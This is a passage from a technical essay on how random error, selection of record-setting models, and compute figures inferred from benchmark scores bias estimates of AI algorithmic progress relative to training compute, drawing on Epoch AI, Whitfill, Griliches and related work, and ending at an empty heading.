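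Research compute is the AI input most exposed to this error, because analysts often estimate it from the chips a laboratory has and must guess how many are in use. The analogy with factories fails because chip use has no regular cycle and could drift in one direction for years. Factories fill up again after a recession, so the errors roughly cancel over a full cycle.

### Investment that nobody records

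When a company buys a computer system, statisticians record an investment. The company may then spend two years rewriting its procedures, retraining its staff and cleaning up its data to make the system useful. Statisticians count the wages for that work as a cost but leave out much of what the work produces. Economists call the assets it produces intangible capital.

Leaving out intangible assets distorts the residual twice. While a company is building an asset, it uses staff time but records no output from that work, so productivity seems to fall. Later the asset raises output but isn't recorded as an input, so productivity seems to rise by more than it really does. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after the shape of the dip and recovery.

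The size of the error follows from the same bookkeeping that Jorgenson and Griliches used for errors in investment prices. Let w be the share of unrecorded investment in total output, and v the share of unrecorded capital in total input. Then:

error in productivity growth = v × (growth of unrecorded capital − growth of recorded inputs) − w × (growth of unrecorded investment − growth of recorded output)

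Take both shares as 5%. Early in a technology's spread, unrecorded investment might grow 30 points a year faster than recorded output, while the stock it feeds grows only 5 points faster than recorded inputs. The error is:

(0.05 × 5) − (0.05 × 30) = −1.25 points a year

Some years later, investment has settled down and grows in line with output, but the stock is still growing 15 points faster than other inputs. The error is then +0.75 points. When the stock also settles down, the error almost disappears. The numbers in this example are invented, but an error of 1.25 points would hide the entire American residual of 1.2% a year from 1948 to 1996.

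Measuring the shares is the hard part. Hulten describes the problem for research and development, the best-studied intangible. A company does its research for its own use, so the resulting knowledge has no market price or separate stream of income. Economists therefore have no ready figure for how much of it exists, how fast it is growing or what weight to give it.

He also points out that the national totals for labour and capital already include the scientists and their equipment. If research earned society no more than it earned the company paying for it, those inputs would account for its whole effect and research would add nothing to the residual. Research therefore adds to the residual only through the benefits that spill over to others.

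The J-curve can also explain away disappointing productivity figures too easily, because those figures are consistent with both a technology that will soon raise productivity and one that never will. Testing the theory requires separate evidence of the hidden investment, or waiting long enough to see whether productivity rises later.

Research effort is the AI input with this weakness, because laboratories pay in one year for data, software tools and experimental results that they also use in later years. Recorded effort therefore runs ahead of algorithmic progress at first and falls behind it later, so the return to research looks too low and then too high. The analogy fails for the algorithmic residual, because analysts calculate it by subtracting only the contribution of training compute, so heavy research spending cannot lower it.

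### One price index and the recovery of the 1980s

Part of the measured recovery in American manufacturing productivity in the 1980s arose because statisticians corrected one price series but not related ones. Until 1986 the national accounts treated computer prices as constant. The Bureau of Economic Analysis then introduced an index that tracked the price of a computer of fixed quality by estimating what buyers pay for each feature. This index fell by about 15% a year or more. According to Griliches, it alone produced about a third of the decade's apparent recovery in manufacturing productivity.

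He thought the index was right and the problem was applying it to only one product. Computer makers buy large quantities of semiconductors, and the accounts had no similar index for those. Suppose semiconductors make up half of a manufacturer's costs and their quality-adjusted price falls 15% a year, but statisticians record no fall. They understate the growth of the manufacturer's inputs by about 8 percentage points a year, and the missing input growth appears as productivity growth in computer making.

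The error also affected research on other questions. Griliches compared productivity growth across 143 manufacturing industries with the share of sales that each spent on research. The slope of that relationship estimates the extra return on research spending. For 1978 to 1989 he got 0.30, or 30% a year, but only 0.12 without the computer industry. A reader could conclude that research was still paying off or that it had largely stopped, depending on whether that one industry was included.

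Griliches then adjusted the prices of the components that computer makers bought, applied a similar index to semiconductors, and allowed for the arrival of cheap generic drugs in pharmaceuticals. The estimates became 0.46 with computers and 0.35 without them. These corrections lowered measured productivity growth in computers, the outlying industry, and raised it in the other two, and the evidence for declining returns disappeared. Griliches thought it most likely that the data were too poor to show whether the underlying trend had changed, so he did not take this as proof that returns had held up. He observed that the slowdown in American productivity had lasted longest in construction, finance and other services, where output is hardest to measure.

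The argument resumed when productivity growth slowed after 2004. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf found that more accurate prices for computer hardware did not explain the slowdown this time.

Estimates of AI compute have the same weakness whenever analysts derive them from spending, because they have to divide by a price that changes quickly and differs between buyers. Analysts who know which chips a laboratory used and for how long can count the operations directly, without a price index.

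## Random error in training compute estimates

Analysts who estimate a model's training compute from the chips used to train it rarely get the exact figure. They may not know how long the chips ran or how close the software came to the chips' top speed, so some estimates are too high and others too low. These errors mostly cancel across many models, so the estimated growth rate of training compute is about right. But they don't cancel when an analyst uses the same estimates to measure how much an extra unit of compute improves a model. Random errors then make compute look less useful than it is, and the analyst attributes too much of the progress to algorithms.

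### The regression behind many estimates

Many estimates of algorithmic progress come from a regression, a statistical fit that predicts one quantity from several others. The analyst collects models whose capability, training compute and release date are on record, and fits:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b × date + constant

Here k is the gain in capability from one more log point of compute among models of the same date, and b is the yearly gain among models with the same compute. Dividing b by k gives algorithmic progress, g(A), which is the extra compute, in log points, that would have improved models as much as a year of better algorithms did.

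Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) applied this method to about 230 models published between 2012 and 2023 in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They measured performance by how well each model predicted the next word in standard text collections. Instead of compute, they used the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of training data, because compute is roughly six times the product of the two. They estimated a scaling coefficient and a date coefficient for each input, divided the date coefficient by the scaling coefficient, and added the two results. The compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or fell by about 2.7x a year, which later work usually rounds to 3x.

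Ho and colleagues extrapolated from 2014 to 2023 and estimated that better algorithms were equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a million-fold, so it accounted for slightly under two thirds of the total gain. They warned that the two contributions are hard to separate because training runs grew at the same time as algorithms improved.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes the simplest version of the regression, using a combined benchmark score to measure capability. This version gives the 20x a year listed among the published estimates, with an interval from 7x to 40x. The paper's main method gives 6x and takes k from model families in which one developer trained several sizes with the same algorithms and data.

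### How random error moves the credit

Because the date is in the equation, the growth of compute over the years can't help to estimate k. Only differences between models of the same date can. Some of those differences are real and some are errors in the records. The reliability ratio, λ, is the real share:

λ = variance of true compute ÷ (variance of true compute + variance of the error)

Both variances are of log compute among models of the same date. The derivation below assumes classical error, meaning error unrelated to a model's true compute, date or quality.

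Take λ = 0.8. If the records show a model with one log point more compute than others released at the same time, it really had only 0.8 more on average, because models with high recorded figures include a disproportionate number of overestimates. In the running example, true compute grows 4x a year and algorithms improve 3x, so effective compute grows by 2.485 log points. If capability is measured in log points of effective compute, the true k is 1. The analyst's estimate then goes wrong in three steps:

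1. The estimated k is 0.8, because a recorded log point of compute brings only 0.8 of improvement.
2. Compute grew by 1.386 log points in the year, so the analyst credits it with 0.8 × 1.386 = 1.109. Total growth is still 2.485, which leaves 1.376 for the date coefficient instead of 1.099.
3. Algorithmic progress is the ratio, 1.376 ÷ 0.8 = 1.720 log points, or about 5.6x a year.

The error counts twice, since it raises the number on top of the fraction and lowers the one underneath. For any values, in large samples:

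estimated k = λ × k

estimated b = b + (1 − λ) × k × g(T)

Dividing the second line by the first and adding g(T) gives:

estimated g(A) + g(T) = [g(A) + g(T)] ÷ λ

The estimated growth of effective compute is too high by a factor of 1/λ. The estimated growth of training compute is still correct, so training compute's estimated share of the total is the true share multiplied by λ.

| λ | Estimated algorithmic progress | Compute's share of the credit |
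|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x a year | 56% |
| 0.9 | 4.0x | 50% |
| 0.8 | 5.6x | 45% |
| 0.5 | 36x | 28% |

Collecting more models of the same kind narrows the confidence interval but leaves it centered on the wrong number. The date variable accounts for the whole rise in compute over time, so the error has to be compared with the much smaller differences between models released around the same time. This is easy to miss on a chart, because compute growing 4x a year rises a thousandfold in five years, which makes an error of 3x look trivial.

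The two estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* differ in the direction random error would produce. The regression implies a k of about 0.12, while the model families average 0.168. If random error were the only cause, λ would be roughly three quarters. But the evidence is weak, because the families are only three generations of Meta's Llama models with four models each, and their values of k range from 0.12 to 0.20. The newest generation alone gives an estimate of 20x a year, the same as the regression.

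Random error probably biases Ho and colleagues' 2024 result less. The models in their sample span more than eight orders of magnitude of compute, and they kept only those with known parameter counts and dataset sizes. Random error is therefore unlikely to explain why their scaling coefficient for data is so far below the one from controlled experiments.

### What λ is likely to be

Epoch AI labels its compute figures "Confident", "Likely" or "Speculative", and these labels can be used to estimate λ. *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, defines their margins (factors of 3, 10 and 31 either way) as 90% intervals.

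The guide also shows where the errors come from. If a developer reports enough about a model's design and training data, Epoch AI counts the operations. Otherwise it multiplies chip time by the chip's top speed and by utilisation, the fraction of that speed the training run achieved. OpenAI reported that one version of its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days on a single V100 chip. At 125 trillion operations a second and 30% utilisation, the run used 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically reach 30% to 50%, so the true figure could be 1.7 times as high. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, didn't state the arithmetic precision. That could change the estimate by a factor of 4, so Epoch AI downgrades it to "Likely". The GPT-4 estimate relies on second-hand reports about the length of training and the hardware, so Epoch AI labels it "Speculative".

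If the errors follow a normal curve, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations to each side. The standard deviation is then log(3) ÷ 1.645, or 0.67 log points, for "Confident" figures, 1.40 for "Likely" and 2.09 for "Speculative".

λ also depends on how much true compute varies among models of the same date. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts a median of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run. If models are spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, the standard deviation of their compute is 0.66 log points, almost the same as the error in a "Confident" figure, so λ is about 0.5. The table repeats the calculation for wider samples.

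| Range of compute among models of the same date | λ, "Confident" | λ, "Likely" | λ, "Speculative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x (frontier models only) | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 100x | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| 10,000x | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

The regression is close to useless for frontier models, the ones people most want to know about, because restricting the sample to them reduces the real variation in compute but leaves the errors as large as before. A wide sample that includes small academic models has a much better λ, but its k may not hold for the largest models.

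These values of λ are probably too low. Epoch AI also labels a figure "Confident" when the developer reported it, and such a figure may have almost no error. Each label describes the least certain of three numbers (compute, parameters and dataset size), so the compute figure may be more accurate than its label suggests. Some random errors also leave k unbiased instead of shrinking it. If an analyst assumes 40% utilisation for every model while the real values vary between 30% and 50%, the recorded figures vary less than the true ones. This is called Berkson error, and it is unrelated to the recorded figure, whereas classical error is unrelated to the true one. Careful best guesses tend to produce Berkson error, and many "Speculative" figures are best guesses. Epoch AI also infers some compute figures from benchmark scores. The errors in those figures aren't random, and Epoch AI advises excluding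 the figures from any analysis that relates compute to benchmarks.

λ can also change over time. Since laboratories disclose less about their largest models than they used to, a sample of recent frontier models probably has a lower λ than an older one. If it fell from 0.8 to 0.5, separate regressions for the two periods would show algorithmic progress jumping from 5.6x to 36x a year, although nothing had changed except the quality of the records.

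### Correcting a split between compute and algorithms

The same problem affects estimates of what AI progress is worth to the people who use it. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, ran an experiment with over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each worked either alone or with one of thirteen language models, assigned at random. Each year of progress in the models reduced the logarithm of task time by 0.083, or about 8%. A tenfold increase in training compute reduced it by 0.061. Compute grew about 6.2x a year, so its contribution was:

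log10(6.2) × 0.061 = 0.048 a year

Merali attributed the remaining 0.035 to algorithmic progress and compared it to the Solow residual.

The formula for the joint regression doesn't apply directly, because these numbers come from two separate regressions. One relates task time to the model's release date, and the other relates it to compute without the date. Errors in compute can't affect the total of 0.083, which comes from the first regression. They only shrink the 0.048 attributed to compute and raise the residual by the same amount. λ is also higher than in the joint regression, because it depends on all the differences in compute among the thirteen models, including those that come from their dates.

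With λ = 0.8, compute's true contribution would be 0.048 ÷ 0.8 = 0.060, and the residual would fall to 0.023. With λ = 0.58, the residual would be zero. If the thirteen models' compute were spread evenly over a factor of 100, λ would be 0.8 for estimates Epoch AI labels "Confident" and 0.47 for those it labels "Likely". Errors of the size Epoch AI considers normal could therefore account for the whole algorithmic share.

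Correcting only for random error would overstate the contribution of compute, however. Newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, so if a regression omits the date, its estimate of the effect of compute includes part of the effect of algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, k is about 0.12 with the date in the regression and 0.22 without it. Merali's total has a separate problem because the date regression includes the people who worked without AI and gives them a release date of November 2022. The yearly gain therefore mixes the benefit of newer models with the benefit of having a model at all.

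The uncertainty from the small sample is larger than any of these corrections. The compute coefficient of 0.061 has a standard error of 0.059, which puts compute's yearly contribution between −0.04 and 0.14, so compute could explain none of the gain or more than all of it. Recruiting more participants would narrow that range but wouldn't raise λ, because participants who use the same model share the same compute figure.

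### Picking the cheapest model

Random error causes a different problem for estimates that hold capability fixed. Analysts usually fit the trend line only to models that set a new record for low compute at a given capability level. A model can set a record because its developers needed little compute to train it or because somebody underestimated its compute. If analysts included every model at that level, errors in compute would do little harm, because overestimates and underestimates would balance.

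The highest published estimates come from this method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly developers learn to match an existing capability with less compute. This catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier, partly because later developers can train on the output of earlier models. The analysis combines Epoch AI's compute figures with a benchmark index from the company Artificial Analysis, and fits a line through the record-setting models at each level of the index. A weighted average of the lines gives about 60x a year, and their median gives 16x. After weighing other evidence, the author expects about 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

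*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* directly compares models in ten overlapping bands of capability and finds yearly gains in training compute efficiency from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. The paper also shows how badly a short gap between releases can distort a yearly rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that gain were repeated every month for a year, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

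Picking record-setters biases compute estimates downward even if algorithms never improve. Suppose every model at a given level of capability used the same compute. Each model's recorded figure is right on average, but the lowest of several figures is too low on average, and it gets lower as more models arrive.

| Models at the level | Lowest figure is too low by, "Confident" | Lowest figure is too low by, "Likely" |
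|---|---|---|
| 1 | no bias | no bias |
| 2 | 1.5x | 2.2x |
| 5 | 2.2x | 5.1x |
| 10 | 2.8x | 8.6x |
| 20 | 3.5x | 14x |

If ten models reach the level within a year, random error alone makes algorithms seem to have improved by 2.8x with "Confident" figures and by 8.6x with "Likely" ones. If the ten arrive within six months, the yearly rates become 7.8x and 74x. Each additional model adds less to the false gain, so the error distorts short series most, and many of these series are short.

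When models do differ in compute, the one with the lowest recorded compute usually did use relatively little, and λ determines how much of the recorded gap is real and how much is error. With λ at 0.5, the lowest of ten recorded figures would typically be 4.3x below the average, and error would account for a factor of 2.1 of that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduces a further bias by requiring at least three record-setting models in each band. If the first model's compute was underestimated, later models will seldom beat it, and the band is likely to be excluded. The remaining bands are more often those where the first model's compute was overestimated.

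MIRI's results change with data quality as this predicts. The median across capability levels falls from 70x a year with every available compute figure to 16x with only "Confident" and "Likely" figures, and to 13x with only "Confident" figures. The weighted average changes much less (55x, 57x and 47x for the same three sets) because it gives no weight to the highest levels, where the records are fewest and noisiest.

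The author accepts that noisy estimates are a particular problem for this method. An early version gave about 200x, largely because Epoch AI's database had wrong compute figures for a couple of models, which the author has since corrected. One critic argued that the result depended on two models with unusually high compute, Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The author reran the analysis without them and got 44x for the weighted average and still 16x for the median, and the critic withdrew that claim. When the author left out the record-setting models one at a time, most of the lines stayed steep.

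These checks show that the result doesn't depend on one or two models, but they can't rule out selection bias. When an analyst drops a record-setter, the model with the next-lowest compute estimate replaces it, and that model was selected in the same way. The author's more general reply is stronger. Most of the estimates are above 3x a year even at the low end, and the 3x figure covered only pre-training, so we should expect a higher figure for all training. The critic agreed that 3x is too low for catch-up. If bias had inflated the 16x median by a factor of two or three, the corrected figure would still be 5x or more.

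The paper that makes the direct comparisons calls the method "quite unreliable" and uses it only to check its main estimate of 6x, which is not far from the 10x median. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, trusts the approach less because lines through a handful of models sometimes give rates like 30,000x a year, and he looks mainly at the median. He still thinks that progress of several times a year is likely, partly because different approaches all suggest rapid rates, though he grants that they share similar weaknesses. Random error in compute affects most of these approaches, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

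### Remedies

An analyst can put a range around the answer by running the regression in reverse, which means predicting log compute from capability and date. Errors in compute now sit in the quantity being predicted, where they cancel, and the date coefficient shows directly how fast the compute for a given capability falls. But any differences in capability that don't come from compute, such as noisy tests or one laboratory having better algorithms than another, now cause the trouble. Let ρ be the share of the variation in capability, among models of the same date, that comes from compute. Then:

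reverse estimate of g(A) + g(T) = ρ × [g(A) + g(T)]

The ordinary regression overstates algorithmic progress and the reverse regression understates it, so the true rate is between the two estimates. In the running example, where the true rate is 3x a year, the estimates are 5.6x and 1.8x when λ and ρ are both 0.8. When both are 0.5, the estimates are 36x and 0.87x, and a rate below 1x would mean that algorithms got worse. The range is valid only if neither the errors nor the quality of a lab's algorithms is related to how much compute the lab uses.

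A second, independent estimate of each model's compute, which economists call an instrument, would give a single value of k instead of a range. Epoch AI's two methods could supply one, since chip time and a count of operations use different information. Regressing capability on the second estimate, with the date included, gives k multiplied by that estimate's own λ. Regressing the first estimate on the second, again with the date, gives the same λ. Dividing the first result by the second gives the true k.

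Using one compute estimate as an instrument for another works only if their errors are independent. If both depend on the same leaked number, they share its error and k still comes out too low. Both estimation methods also need details that developers of closed models rarely publish, so the remedy is easiest to use for open models, whose compute is already the best known. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) also suggests an instrument, but for a different problem, which is that laboratories choose how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. A second measurement of the same compute wouldn't solve that, because the instrument would have to change how much compute laboratories use without changing their algorithms.

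When there is no second estimate, an analyst can make the data worse on purpose and see what happens. If Epoch AI's labels give the right size for the errors, the analyst adds random noise with the same variance to every compute figure, repeats the regression many times and averages the results. Then the analyst does the same with twice as much added variance. In the running example with λ = 0.8:

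| Noise added, as a multiple of the error variance | Estimated progress, log points | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.720 | 5.6x |
| 1 | 2.341 | 10x |
| 2 | 2.963 | 19x |

Each dose of noise raises the estimate by 0.621 log points. The original data already contain one dose, so subtracting its effect from the original estimate gives 1.720 − 0.621 = 1.099, which is the true 3x. This correction depends on the assumed size of the errors. If the labels imply twice the real variance, the analyst subtracts too much and gets 1.6x.

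The same test works on methods that select the models trained with the least compute. An analyst could add noise to the compute figures behind the 16x and 60x estimates, let the procedure choose new record-setters each time, and see how quickly the estimated rate rises. If one round of added noise raised the median from 16x to 40x, a large part of the 16x would probably be error as well. If the median barely moved, random error would be a poor explanation for such fast catch-up.

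## Errors linked to how good a model or its algorithms are

Unlike random error, some errors are related to how good the models are. A laboratory decides how much compute to use for a model after seeing how well its algorithms work in small experiments, so compute and algorithms are related, and a regression would divide the credit between them wrongly even if the records were perfect. Analysts also estimate some compute figures from the model's own test scores, so the measured input depends directly on the output.

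### Laboratories choose compute after seeing their algorithms

The regression that Ho and colleagues used treats the quality of algorithms as a function of the date alone. Whitfill points out that, taken literally, this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than universities. He adds a term, ε, for how far a laboratory's algorithms are above or below the average for their date. To keep the algebra short, he considers only the size of the training dataset, D, and ignores the size of the model. He also ignores the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.) This gives:

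log(loss) = constant − β × log(D) − β_year × date − β × ε

β is the scaling exponent, the speed at which loss falls as the dataset grows. β_year is the yearly improvement from better algorithms, and β_year ÷ β is algorithmic progress. Nobody records ε, so its effect ends up in the estimates of β and β_year.

Whitfill's theorem gives the direction of the resulting bias. Let C be Cov(log D, ε), the covariance between dataset size and unrecorded quality, and let V be the variance of log D after removing its time trend. The theorem has four conditions:

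- Cov(log D, date) > 0: datasets grow over time.
- β > 0: more data helps.
- β_year > 0: algorithms improve.
- C > −V: laboratories with better algorithms don't use drastically smaller datasets.

Then, in large samples:

sign of the bias in β_year ÷ β = −(sign of C)

Whitfill considers the first three conditions very mild. If the fourth failed, laboratories with good algorithms would use so little data that, in the regression, more data would seem to make models worse.

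If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, an analyst comparing models of the same date attributes the effect of both to data and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use less data, the analyst overestimates it. Whitfill finds it hard to say which is more likely. Companies with strong data-engineering teams probably have both large datasets and good algorithms. But a company whose algorithms are far ahead can release the best model with a modest dataset, so it has no reason to pay for a larger one.

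Whitfill tested the theorem by simulation, using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues' sample. He set β to 0.37 and true progress to 45% a year, roughly half of what they had found. He drew ε at random, with a standard deviation of half the average progress since the base year, and ran 1,000 simulations for each correlation between ε and log D. The regression estimated progress at 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5 and at 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on his assumption about how much laboratories' algorithms differ.

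His proof also gives the size of the bias. The same algebra works with training compute in place of data, and in growth rates it becomes:

estimated g(A) + g(T) = [g(A) + g(T)] × V ÷ (V + C)

Classical error, which inflates the same sum by 1/λ, is a special case. Suppose all laboratories have equally good algorithms, but the records of log compute contain a random error u. When u is positive, the model performs worse than its recorded compute would suggest, exactly as if its algorithms were worse by u, so ε = −u. Because true compute is unrelated to u, C = −Var(u) and V is the variance of true compute plus Var(u). The factor V ÷ (V + C) is then the variance of recorded compute divided by the variance of true compute, which is 1/λ. In this case, the theorem's fourth condition requires only that true compute varies.

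The table applies the formula to the running example, where algorithms really improve 3x a year.

| Relation between compute and unrecorded quality | C ÷ V | Estimated algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3x |
| Better algorithms go with more compute | +0.25 | 1.8x |
| Better algorithms go with less compute | −0.25 | 6.9x |
| Random error only, with λ = 0.8 | −0.20 | 5.6x |
| Random error with λ = 0.8, and better algorithms go with more compute to the same degree | 0 | 3x |

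In the last row, two errors happen to cancel, so the analyst gets the right answer. Cleaning up the compute records would remove only the random error, and the estimate would fall from 3x to 1.8x. Better data can therefore make an estimate worse, and a fall after a correction doesn't show that the earlier estimate was too high.

### Two values for the worth of data

Whitfill's evidence that selection matters in practice is that two kinds of study give very different values of β. Experiments that train models of several sizes with the same algorithms give about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' historical data give about 0.04. Ten times as much data removes 57% of the loss that depends on data at the higher value, but only 9% at the lower one. Because algorithmic progress is β_year ÷ β, Whitfill's first-pass estimate is that Ho and colleagues overstated it about ninefold. He adds that the two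 kinds of study could differ for many reasons besides selection. The original Chinchilla experiments, whose constants *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* lists, gave 0.28. With that value, the overstatement would be about sevenfold.

Selection can't explain the whole gap. If the true β is 0.37, selection would produce an estimate of 0.04 only if C were −0.89 × V. Laboratories' algorithms would then have to differ nearly as much as their datasets do, and laboratories with better algorithms would almost always have to have smaller datasets.

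Whitfill's formula also creates a problem for this explanation. The ninefold figure assumes that β_year is right, but his proof shows that when selection pushes the estimate of β down, it pushes the estimate of β_year up. Take measured progress of 0.9 log points a year, twice the value in his simulation, and dataset growth of 0.95, the rate that his simulated results imply. If C explained the whole gap, true progress would be:

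0.108 × (0.9 + 0.95) − 0.95 = −0.75

Algorithms would have lost half their efficiency every year. The implied progress is negative for any dataset growth above about 0.11 log points a year. For true progress not to be negative, β can be at most about 0.08, so C can explain little more than a doubling of the exponent.

This limit also applies to random error, which is a special case of C. Random error alone would need a λ of 0.11. If the true dataset sizes of models released at the same time had a standard deviation of just one log point, the typical recorded size would have to be wrong by a factor of 18. Errors that large are very unlikely in a sample limited to models with known dataset sizes.

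According to Whitfill, Ho and colleagues' own explanation is the scale of the models in their sample. Small models did cause errors in an influential 2020 study led by Jared Kaplan, which got its scaling exponents wrong partly for that reason. But the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used models with fewer than 30 million parameters and found that loss fell with compute to the power 0.093. Another set of controlled experiments gave exponents of 0.092 to 0.106, and Chinchilla gave 0.154. These exponents are for compute, not data, but they differ by a factor of 1.7 at most, so small size alone probably doesn't produce a ninefold gap.

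The shape of the regression may matter more. The experiments include a floor for the loss (1.69 in Chinchilla), and only the part above the floor shrinks as training grows. Ho and colleagues' preferred version has no floor, because they couldn't estimate one reliably from their data. With the Chinchilla constants and a model so large that its size no longer limits it, raising the dataset from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read) lowers the loss from 2.34 to 2.03. Fitting a curve without a floor to those two points gives an exponent of 0.06, although the true one is 0.28. For datasets a hundred times smaller, the fitted exponent is 0.14. Ho and colleagues' regression includes a term with an exponent of 0.04, which hardly changes as data grows and so may be acting as the missing floor.

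If so, the gap is weak evidence about algorithmic progress. Omitting the floor can shrink β and β_year together and leave their ratio about right. Ho and colleagues report that including the floor doesn't change their halving time. Selection could still bias the estimate in either direction, but the ninefold figure doesn't measure the size of that bias.

### Compute figures worked out from test scores

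When a developer discloses almost nothing about a training run, Epoch AI sometimes infers the compute from the model's performance. According to Epoch AI's guide to its database, analysts use models with known compute to fit a curve for each benchmark that relates score to compute, then look up the compute that matches the closed model's score. They test the curves by leaving out some of the scores, and they combine the estimate with anything else they know about the developer's chips.

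For a comparison of Chinese and other models, using data up to January 2025, Epoch AI estimated training compute from benchmark scores for 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It kept these estimates out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than most. Its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP puts Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25, based on both benchmark scores and known hardware details. The same list puts Claude Opus 4 at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26, partly by extrapolating up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the Sonnet figure still depends on benchmark scores, so does the Opus figure.

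Inferred figures are reasonable for studying how fast compute grows, and Epoch AI found that adding the 11 models didn't noticeably change its trends. But using them to divide progress between compute and algorithms is circular. In the running example, a new model has four times the compute of last year's models and algorithms three times as good, so it scores as well as a model with last year's algorithms and 12 times the compute. An analyst who fitted the curves to last year's models therefore estimates that compute grew 12x. Effective compute also grew 12x, so dividing one by the other leaves 1x for algorithms. The result would be 1x however much the algorithms had improved, because the analyst has already counted their improvement as compute.

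A partly inferred compute figure lowers the residual attributed to algorithmic progress. Suppose an analyst takes the geometric mean of a correct hardware estimate, 4x, and an inferred one, 12x. Recorded compute then grows 6.9x, and algorithmic progress comes out at 1.7x instead of 3x. If the analyst used direct estimates for earlier models and this mixture only for the newest one, algorithmic progress would seem to slow from 3x to 1.7x even though its true rate hadn't changed.

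Epoch AI reduces the error by fitting its curves to similar models. For the leading language models of 2024, it used only models whose algorithms were about as efficient as those of Meta's Llama 3 family, or better. But an analyst who uses the resulting figures to attribute progress is already assuming how good the algorithms are. If a closed laboratory's algorithms are twice as good as those of the models behind the curve, its inferred compute is twice the true figure, and its lead in algorithms is wrongly attributed to compute.

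Epoch AI advises leaving out inferred figures. This removes the circularity but also excludes some of the best-known closed models, so the result mostly describes developers who disclose more. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* builds its capability scale without assuming any link to compute, but the compute figures can still depend on capability.

### Gains that grow with scale

Compute and algorithms can also be linked because some algorithms help more in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests this by starting with a small Transformer and swapping out individual components introduced over the years. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, made training 7.9 times as efficient, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7 times. An analyst who multiplies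 published gains from individual inventions will therefore overstate progress.

The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, tuning the learning rate (how strongly each training step changes the model) for each design. The loss above a floor of 1.9 fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.093 for a modern Transformer, 0.089 for one with early components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. Later refinements to the Transformer barely changed the exponent, but switching from the LSTM to a Transformer raised it much more.

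The team extended these curves to the training runs of 2023 and added estimates for inventions it hadn't tested. The total gain over the LSTM was 3,360x. The switch to the Transformer contributed 352x, and the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data contributed 3.7x. Together they make about 1,300x, which is 88% of the total gain on a log scale (log(1,300) ÷ log(3,360)). The abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, also titled *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, gives a total of 6,930x and a share "close to 90%". The 3,360x total comes from a later version and is about half as large, but the share is nearly the same.

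The total is very uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, and the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP stayed the same, the total would range from 485x to 35,860x. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout that range. The Chinchilla part is calculated by assuming that developers had previously followed Kaplan's rule, but for many models nobody knows what rule they followed.

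Whether such gains belong to compute or to algorithms depends on the reference point. A February 2026 post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, gives an example. Suppose everyone switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and invents nothing afterwards. The Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. An analyst who measures progress against the LSTM finds a tenfold gain over those seven years, or 39% a year, although only the scale of the training runs has changed.

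The fitted exponents are 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so each log point of compute used on a Transformer is equivalent to 0.093 ÷ 0.067 = 1.39 log points used on an LSTM. If compute grows 4x a year, or 1.386 log points, an analyst who measures in LSTM terms records an extra 0.39 × 1.386 = 0.54 log points of effective compute, while one who measures in Transformer terms records no extra. The 0.54 is about half of the 1.10 attributed to algorithms in the running example. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* made the same comparison for a series of increasingly large modern models and found growth of 63% a year against the LSTM and 0% against an ordinary Transformer.

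In the fitted curves, the compute gap between the two designs also depends on the direction of the comparison. A Transformer could match a 10^23 FLOP LSTM with about 650 times less compute, but an LSTM would need about 8,000 times more compute to match a 10^23 FLOP Transformer.

Historical data barely distinguish between these descriptions. Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of their regression, including three in which the scaling exponents could differ or change over time. Their preferred version, with fixed exponents, explained about 91% of the variation in models it wasn't fitted to, and the three alternatives explained 88% to 91%. Regressions that fit almost equally well can therefore attribute progress to quite different sources. This also affects forecasts that assume algorithms improve at the same rate whatever happens to compute.

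### Ho's reply

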